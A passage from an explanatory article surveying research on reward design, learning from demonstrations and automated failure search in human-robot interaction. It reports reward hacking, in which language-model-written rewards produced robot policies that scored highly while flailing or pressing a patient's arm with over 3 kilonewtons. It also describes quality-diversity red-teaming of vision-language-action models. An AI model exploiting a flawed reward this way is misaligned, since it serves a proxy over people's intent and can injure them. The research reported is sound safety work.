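Sanneman also proposed four measures of how well a machine's reward matches a person's. An analysis of participants' results found two underlying components: feature alignment, which is agreement on what matters and how much, and policy alignment, which is agreement on what to do. A machine can have policy alignment without feature alignment. In Catcher, for example, rewarding closeness to the fruit leads to much the same play as rewarding each catch. Someone who compared only the behaviour would miss the difference, which could matter if the game changed. Sanneman is now an assistant professor at Arizona State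 University, according to ASU's *Lindsay Sanneman*.

### Scoring a reward before training

Booth and Knox later helped develop the trajectory alignment coefficient, a way to check a reward without training an agent on it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of several courses of behaviour with the ranking that the reward implies. If there are no ties, it is (P − Q)/(P + Q), where P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. A score of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

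Their example is a reward for a car that gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driving policy with a 10% chance of crashing earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, which most people would not do. The reward matches people's preferences on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A weakness of the coefficient is that it counts every pair equally, so the score looks fairly good even though the one disagreement is about whether to risk a crash.

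In a test of the coefficient, eleven practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for the Hungry Thirsty world. Many of the rewards came from Booth's earlier study. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. However, the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the task's own measure of success, so it contained no human error. The study also did not count the time a real expert would need to produce a ranking.

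In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven practitioners each wrote a reward for a simulated Moon lander by setting eight weights, using preferences from a human expert. Stone was a co-author, but Booth and Knox were not. Agents trained on the rewards of the six people who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. People who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, so the researchers also built a version that a program can use to learn a reward from preferences. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, this version captured different driving styles better than the standard method.

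### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do the trial and error of reward design themselves. A model writes several reward functions as code, a program trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares such methods on simulated robots and cites Booth's study on how hard reward design is for experts. Rewards from these methods typically far outperform human-written ones on benchmarks.

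High scores did not always mean good behaviour. Of 67 policies that the researchers checked on a humanoid robot, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and all nine made the robot move unnaturally. Some made it flail when it should have walked or crawled. A robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch also pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

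Only two people, both authors, rated the behaviour, and they agreed less about whether it looked natural than about whether the robot had done the task. Beyond these ratings, the researchers also wrote simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked on the spot, and these earned a similar reward for walking or crawling. The benchmark's reward therefore had the same kind of fault as P25's, and a better search would only exploit it more.

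Describing the task in more detail may not help much. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) found that a language model given an extremely detailed description of the desired reward often did no better than one given none. They got better results by having language models propose what to measure, then learning how to weight those measures from preferences between imagined outcomes, such as a strict lockdown with few critical Covid cases and a looser one with more cases. They used the trajectory alignment coefficient to judge the results. The preferences came from a known reward or from a language model, so the method still needs to be tested with people.

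### Booth's work on policy

Booth calls specification design "central to AI safety" in a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. She also asks how a person can know that a system has learned the intended meaning.

She also thinks technical work needs policy alongside it. In an interview with Brown's computer science department, she traces this view to an earlier job at Google. Parents had complained that a search for dinosaurs did not show pterodactyls, which are not dinosaurs, and someone had to decide whether to give people the wrong answer they expected. Her Senate fellowship was a programme of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. She has since led a summer school on AI policy for students.

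In 2026 Booth won a CAREER award, a grant from the US National Science Foundation for early-career faculty. According to Brown CS's *Serena Booth Receives An NSF CAREER Award*, the funded project will model the systematic mistakes people make when giving instructions, so that a machine can infer what they meant. It will also combine different kinds of input, such as preferences, demonstrations and explanations, and learn separate rewards for people who want different things.

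P25's reward shows how difficult this could be. A machine would have to infer that P25 valued not being thirsty only as a step towards eating, but the four numbers alone do not contain that information.

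## Building human-machine teams and finding where they fail: Matthew Gombolay and Stefanos Nikolaidis

Booth found that even experienced practitioners struggle to express what they want as numbers. Working with Shah, Matthew Gombolay and Stefanos Nikolaidis had machines learn from people's actions instead. Gombolay's program learned from experts' scheduling decisions, and Nikolaidis's robot learned by swapping jobs with its human partner. Nikolaidis later began searching for situations in which such teams fail.

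### Learning an expert's priorities

On a maternity ward, a resource nurse decides which bed each patient gets and which nurse looks after them. There are far too many possible schedules for a computer to check them all. Experienced nurses manage with rules of thumb. They can usually name the things they consider, but find it harder to explain how they weigh them. Gombolay, Shah and colleagues developed apprenticeship scheduling, which learns these priorities from the expert's decisions:

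1. Describe each task that the expert could start now with a list of numbers, such as its deadline and its distance.
2. Compare the task the expert chose with each task they passed over. Subtract the passed-over task's numbers from the chosen task's and label the result 1. Subtract the other way round and label that result 0.
3. Attach facts about the whole situation, such as the share of staff who are idle. They are the same for every task, so the subtraction would cancel them out.
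4. Train a classifier on these examples to predict which of two tasks the expert would choose.
5. In a new situation, compare every task with every other and pick the one that wins most often. A second classifier decides whether to start it or wait.

Suppose a worker can do job A (due in 10 minutes, 40 metres away), job B (due in 30 minutes, 5 metres away) or job C (due in 25 minutes, 20 metres away), and chooses A. A minus B is (−20, 35) and A minus C is (−15, 20), and both get the label 1. The program learns that an earlier deadline can outweigh a longer walk. It learns nothing about how B compares with C, because the choice of A doesn't show which of those two the worker would do next.

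Each decision produces several examples, so the method needs few demonstrations. The classifier compares only two tasks at a time, so it also works on problems with more tasks than the training problems had. On artificial scheduling problems, a decision tree was the most accurate classifier, choosing the right task 95% of the time.

For the hospital test, seven resource nurses played a simulation of a ward for a total of two and a half hours and made about 3,000 decisions. Fifteen other nurses then played it with advice from the program on where to put each new patient and who should care for them. The program recommended its top choice in one round and one of its worst in the other, which was sometimes impossible to carry out. The nurses accepted 114 of 129 good recommendations (88.4%) and rejected 112 of 127 bad ones (88.2%).

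The program had clearly learned to tell good decisions from bad ones. It is less certain that its top choices were as good as an expert's, because the nurses only had to tell them from very poor ones, and the researchers did not compare how well the ward ran under each. One room had heart monitors, but the program had no feature for this, so some of the rejected advice sent heart patients to other rooms. Missing features also caused blind spots in Ramakrishnan's agents.

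Staff at Lincoln Laboratory worked on a second test, a naval game in which players use decoys to draw missiles away from a ship. After learning only from 15 games in which the ship survived, the program beat the average human score in 12 of 16 scenarios, though that average included players of varying skill. The researchers also used the program's schedules as a starting point for an exact search, which found the best schedule up to 9.5 times faster.

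### Swapping roles with a robot

Human teams sometimes train by swapping jobs so that each member knows what the others need. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, tried this with a person who places screws and a robot that drills them. Some people prefer to place all the screws first, while others want the robot to drill each one before they place the next.

The training takes place in a virtual workshop and alternates between two phases. First the person places screws and the robot drills. The robot counts the person's actions in each situation to estimate what they will do next. Then they swap roles, and the robot places screws the way it predicts the person would. Whenever the person drills a screw, the program adds a fixed bonus to the reward for doing so in that situation. It then recalculates the robot's policy. The person also sees what the robot predicts they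 will do, so both can adapt.

The researchers randomly assigned 36 people to cross-training or to a comparison group, whose members rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. In both groups, the robot started with a policy that clashed with the person's stated preference. After training, everyone did the task with a real robot.

| Measure | Cross-training | Rating the robot |
|---|---|---|
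| Robot actions that matched the person's preference | 96% | 75% |
| Trust in the robot to do the right thing at the right time (out of 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 |
| Time that person and robot moved at once | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
| Time the person spent waiting | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |

The two times come from only 20 participants, who all wanted to place the next screw while the robot drilled the last one. The cross-training group waited 29% less than the comparison group (7.19 seconds instead of 10.17). Nikolaidis and Shah report a 41% reduction, but 41% is how much longer the comparison group waited.

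It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from swapping roles. A person who takes over the drilling shows the robot exactly what to do, while a person giving ratings only tells it whether its last action was good. A group that demonstrated the drilling without the rest of the training might have done just as well, but the experiment had no such group.

Nikolaidis continued to study adaptation during his doctorate under Siddhartha Srinivasa. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), which he wrote with Forlizzi, Shah, Srinivasa and others, brings together cross-training and later models, including some in which the robot infers what type of partner it has.

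### Decision trees that learn like neural networks

At Georgia Tech, Gombolay's group kept working with decision trees. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, so a person can follow how it reaches a decision. But trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning, because the usual methods make many tiny adjustments, and a tiny change to a yes-or-no threshold usually has no effect.

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, soften the questions. Each one gives a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no:

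q = 1/(1 + e^(−α(w·x − φ))),

where x is the state, w gives the weight of each feature, φ is the threshold and α sets how sharp the question is. The policy mixes the two branches, with a weight of q for "yes" and 1 − q for "no". In Catcher, a question might be whether the fruit is to the right of the paddle. If the fruit is two units to the right, α = 1 and φ = 0, then q is 0.88, and a small change to φ changes it slightly. That is enough for the training to work.

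After training, the program turns the soft tree into an ordinary one by keeping only the most heavily weighted feature in each question and a single action at the end of each branch. This can make the policy worse. The Catcher question compares two positions, so it would stop working with only one of them, unless someone had supplied the difference as a feature. The soft trees did at least as well as neural networks on the tasks the researchers tried, and people found ordinary trees easier to interpret than a network.

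*Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2019) applies readable trees to Gombolay's earlier problem. Experts often use different rules of thumb. If one does the nearest job first and another does the most urgent, a program that pools their decisions may learn a rule that neither uses. The method also learns a short list of numbers for each expert, so that one tree can represent different styles.

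### Learning from imperfect demonstrations

Most people who teach a robot are not experts, and even experts make mistakes, so a robot that copies its teachers will copy their faults. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) tried to avoid this in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-supervised Reward Regression*. Their program first learns a rough policy and reward from the demonstrations. It then replaces more and more of the policy's actions with random ones and fits a curve to the fall in performance. Finally, it learns a new reward that matches this curve.

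The new reward reflects what separates better behaviour from worse, so a robot can use it to improve on its teacher. In a table tennis test, the robot returned the ball faster and with more topspin than in the demonstrations. No one had to rank any behaviour, because the program used the amount of noise it had added instead. But the method only works if the rough reward is good enough to measure the decline, and adding noise won't reveal whether the teacher has misunderstood the task.

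Gombolay's group has since worked on both problems together. *Learning Disentangled Rewards from Heterogeneous, Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2025), by Xue, Chen and Gombolay, deals with teachers who differ in style and also make mistakes. Chen and Gombolay also introduced ELEMENTAL (2025), in which a model that handles text and images proposes what a reward should measure, and the program works out the weights from demonstrations. People therefore don't have to choose the weights, a step many of Booth's participants got wrong. Gombolay's Georgia Tech page also lists a paper on controlling wearable robots without costly training data, which *Science Robotics* accepted in October 2025.

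### Explanations that helped novices and hindered experts

A readable policy helps a team only if people have time to read it. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, where people worked with a robot partner in Minecraft. Some participants could see explanations of the robot's behaviour, including a decision tree of its policy.

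The explanations helped people understand what the robot was doing, but did not always improve the team's performance. Novices benefited from the extra information, although too much of it could overload them. Experts did worse with explanations than without, apparently because the attention they required outweighed the benefit. Kim's recipe experiment could not have shown this, because reading the explanation was the whole task, whereas a person in a team has other work to do at the same time.

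### Searching for a robot arm's failures

Experiments with people can cover only a few situations. At the University of Southern California, Nikolaidis and his doctoral student Matthew Fontaine began using simulation to look for failures that such experiments would miss. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020), they tested a robot arm with shared autonomy. The user steers the arm towards one of two bottles with a joystick, while the robot infers which bottle they want and helps them reach it.

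Looking for the single worst scenario would be of little use, because the answer would be something like a user who always steers the wrong way. Fontaine and Nikolaidis instead used quality diversity, a family of search methods that return many good solutions that differ in chosen ways. Here a "good" solution is a bad failure:

1. Choose the dimensions that matter. One was the distance between the bottles and another was the noise in the user's input.
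2. Divide each dimension into intervals, which gives a grid. With 25 intervals for distance and 100 for noise, it has 2,500 cells.
3. Simulate 100 random scenarios. Put each in its cell and score it by how long the robot takes to reach the right bottle, up to a limit of 10 seconds.
4. Pick a scenario from the grid, change it slightly and simulate the new version. Keep it if its cell is empty or if it is slower than the scenario already there.
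5. Repeat until there have been 10,000 simulations.

The researchers measured how far the user's path strayed from a straight line at five points. They defined noise as the square root of the sum of the squared deviations, so a user who is 2 cm off at every point has a noise of √(5 × 2²), or about 4.5 cm.

This search filled 63% of the grid, compared with 48% for random scenarios and 39% for a standard optimiser that searched only for slow scenarios. Random scenarios mostly have medium distances and medium noise, so they rarely reach the edges of the grid. The optimiser kept finding similar failures.

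Some failures were predictable, such as when very noisy input led the robot to the wrong bottle. But the robot could also fail when the user steered almost perfectly. If one bottle was directly behind the other, the robot stopped at the first and stayed there while the user kept steering towards the second.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis found two causes in the software. The robot's cost function made a nearby bottle look much more likely to be the goal, so as the robot passed the first bottle, it became too confident that this bottle was the goal. The simulated user also pushed the joystick more gently near each point on the path, and the robot's own movement cancelled out the push. Removing the part of the cost function that favoured nearby bottles fixed the problem. A real user could have freed the arm by pushing the joystick as hard as possible, but would have had to work against the robot's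 movement.

They then compared this system with linear blending, which adds the person's command to the robot's in fixed proportions, in this test 0.4 for the person and 0.6 for the robot. Suppose the robot steers left around an obstacle at 2 cm/s while the person steers right at 3 cm/s. The sideways speed is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 3 = 0, so the arm goes straight into the obstacle, although either command alone would have avoided it. The search found many such collisions, as earlier theory had predicted. Srinivasa, Nikolaidis's doctoral adviser, had co-written the original papers on both systems.

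### Cutting the cost of simulation

A joystick task takes seconds to simulate, but a longer task can take minutes, and the search needs thousands of simulations. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) train a neural network to predict what happens in each scenario. The search first runs on these predictions, and only the scenarios it selects go to the simulator. At first the predictions are poor, and the search selects scenarios because of errors in them. The network then learns from the simulator's correct results for those scenarios.

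They tested the method on the joystick task and on one in which a person labels packages while a robot stamps them. For the same number of simulations, it generally found a better set of failures than the original search, though not significantly better in one of the three tests. It saved time only on the package task, because on the joystick task training the network took longer than the simulations it replaced. The search also exposed errors in the researchers' simulator, which they then fixed.

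Fontaine worked on making the search more efficient. The original method changes scenarios at random, while his algorithms learn which changes improve the grid most. An early version left promising areas too quickly, because once it had found a failure that scored 100, another with the same score in the same cell did not count as an improvement. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) gives an example of how a later version avoids this by raising each cell's standard gradually. Five such failures in a row might count as improvements of 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, so the search stays in a promising area for longer.

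These methods build on work from outside robotics. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced the original grid search, MAP-Elites. Julian Togelius and Amy Hoover, who worked with Nikolaidis and Fontaine on generating video game levels, co-authored the paper on the first of Fontaine's improved algorithms.

### Whether simulated people are realistic

All of these searches rely on simulated people, and a real person might never do what the simulated one did. The researchers have responded mainly by reproducing failures on real robots. Fontaine and Nikolaidis did so with a real joystick, and Bhatt and colleagues had a person copy the simulated movements in four scenarios. These tests show that the failures weren't only faults in the simulator, but they don't show how often people would behave that way on their own.

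Bhatt and colleagues argue that an ordinary user study would need a very large number of participants, because the failures are rare. Fontaine and Nikolaidis had suggested a less demanding test, in which researchers arrange the objects as in a known failure and see whether people act in the way that causes it. This would answer the objection more directly than having someone copy the movements. Nikolaidis's longer-term answer is to search over models of behaviour learned from real people.

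The objection matters less when the aim is to find faults in the software. The robot's overconfidence about nearby bottles was a real fault, however likely a user was to push the joystick gently at the wrong moment. Nikolaidis and his colleagues later used the failures to redesign the cost function.

### From finding failures to training on them

Most of these searches use two dimensions, because the number of cells grows very quickly. With ten intervals per dimension, two dimensions need 100 cells and seven need ten million. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, do without cells. They add up the quality of all the solutions and subtract a penalty for each pair that behaves alike:

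score = Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢfⱼ) · exp(−dᵢⱼ²/γ²),

where f is a solution's quality, dᵢⱼ is the difference in behaviour between two solutions, γ sets how different they need to be, and the second sum covers each pair once. Two identical solutions of quality 1 score 2 − 1 = 1, so the copy adds nothing. If they behave very differently, they score almost 2.

The method was competitive with the best existing ones on standard benchmarks and handled many dimensions better. But it requires information about how a small change to a solution would affect its quality and behaviour, which a robot simulator usually can't provide. Using the method to test robots would probably require a predictive network like the one Bhatt and colleagues trained.

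The group's newest work uses failures as training material. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models often fail when the lighting or camera angle changes slightly. A program searches for failures by varying 25 numbers that set the object positions, camera, lighting and colours. If a change makes the instruction wrong, for example by moving a bowl away from the plate it should be next to, the program moves the objects back just far enough to make the instruction correct again.

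The model attempts the task four times in each environment, and the score is the share of attempts that fail, or zero if all four fail. This steers the search away from some of the worst failures, since an environment where the model fails 90% of the time has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of scoring zero. The researchers want at least one success in each environment because they then retrain the model on its own shortest successful attempt. They also mix in some of its original training data to preserve its existing abilities.

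In simulations with three models, this made them more robust in unfamiliar, difficult environments than retraining on random environments or on ones chosen only for their failure rate did. It also helped the models work on a real robot. However, the grid is harder to interpret without something like Kim's concept methods, because its two axes no longer represent dimensions like distance or noise. They summarise the model's internal activations, which have no obvious meaning to a person.

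### Former students

Fontaine finished his doctorate in 2025, won a dissertation award from the Association for Computing Machinery's group on evolutionary computation, and is now a research scientist at Lila Sciences, according to ICAROS Lab. Varun Bhatt and Bryon Tjanaka, who worked on the same methods, are research engineers at the self-driving car company Waymo. Aaquib Tabrez, a former postdoctoral researcher in the group who is now at Cornell, supervised the 2026 study with Nikolaidis and Daniel Seita.

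Several of Gombolay's former students also went into research. His group at Georgia Tech, the CORE Robotics Lab, lists Andrew Silva and Pradyumna Tambwekar at the Toyota Research Institute, and Rohan Paleja at Lincoln Laboratory, where Gombolay once worked. Nakul Gopalan, a former postdoctoral researcher in the group, now runs a laboratory at Arizona State University, where Sanneman also works.
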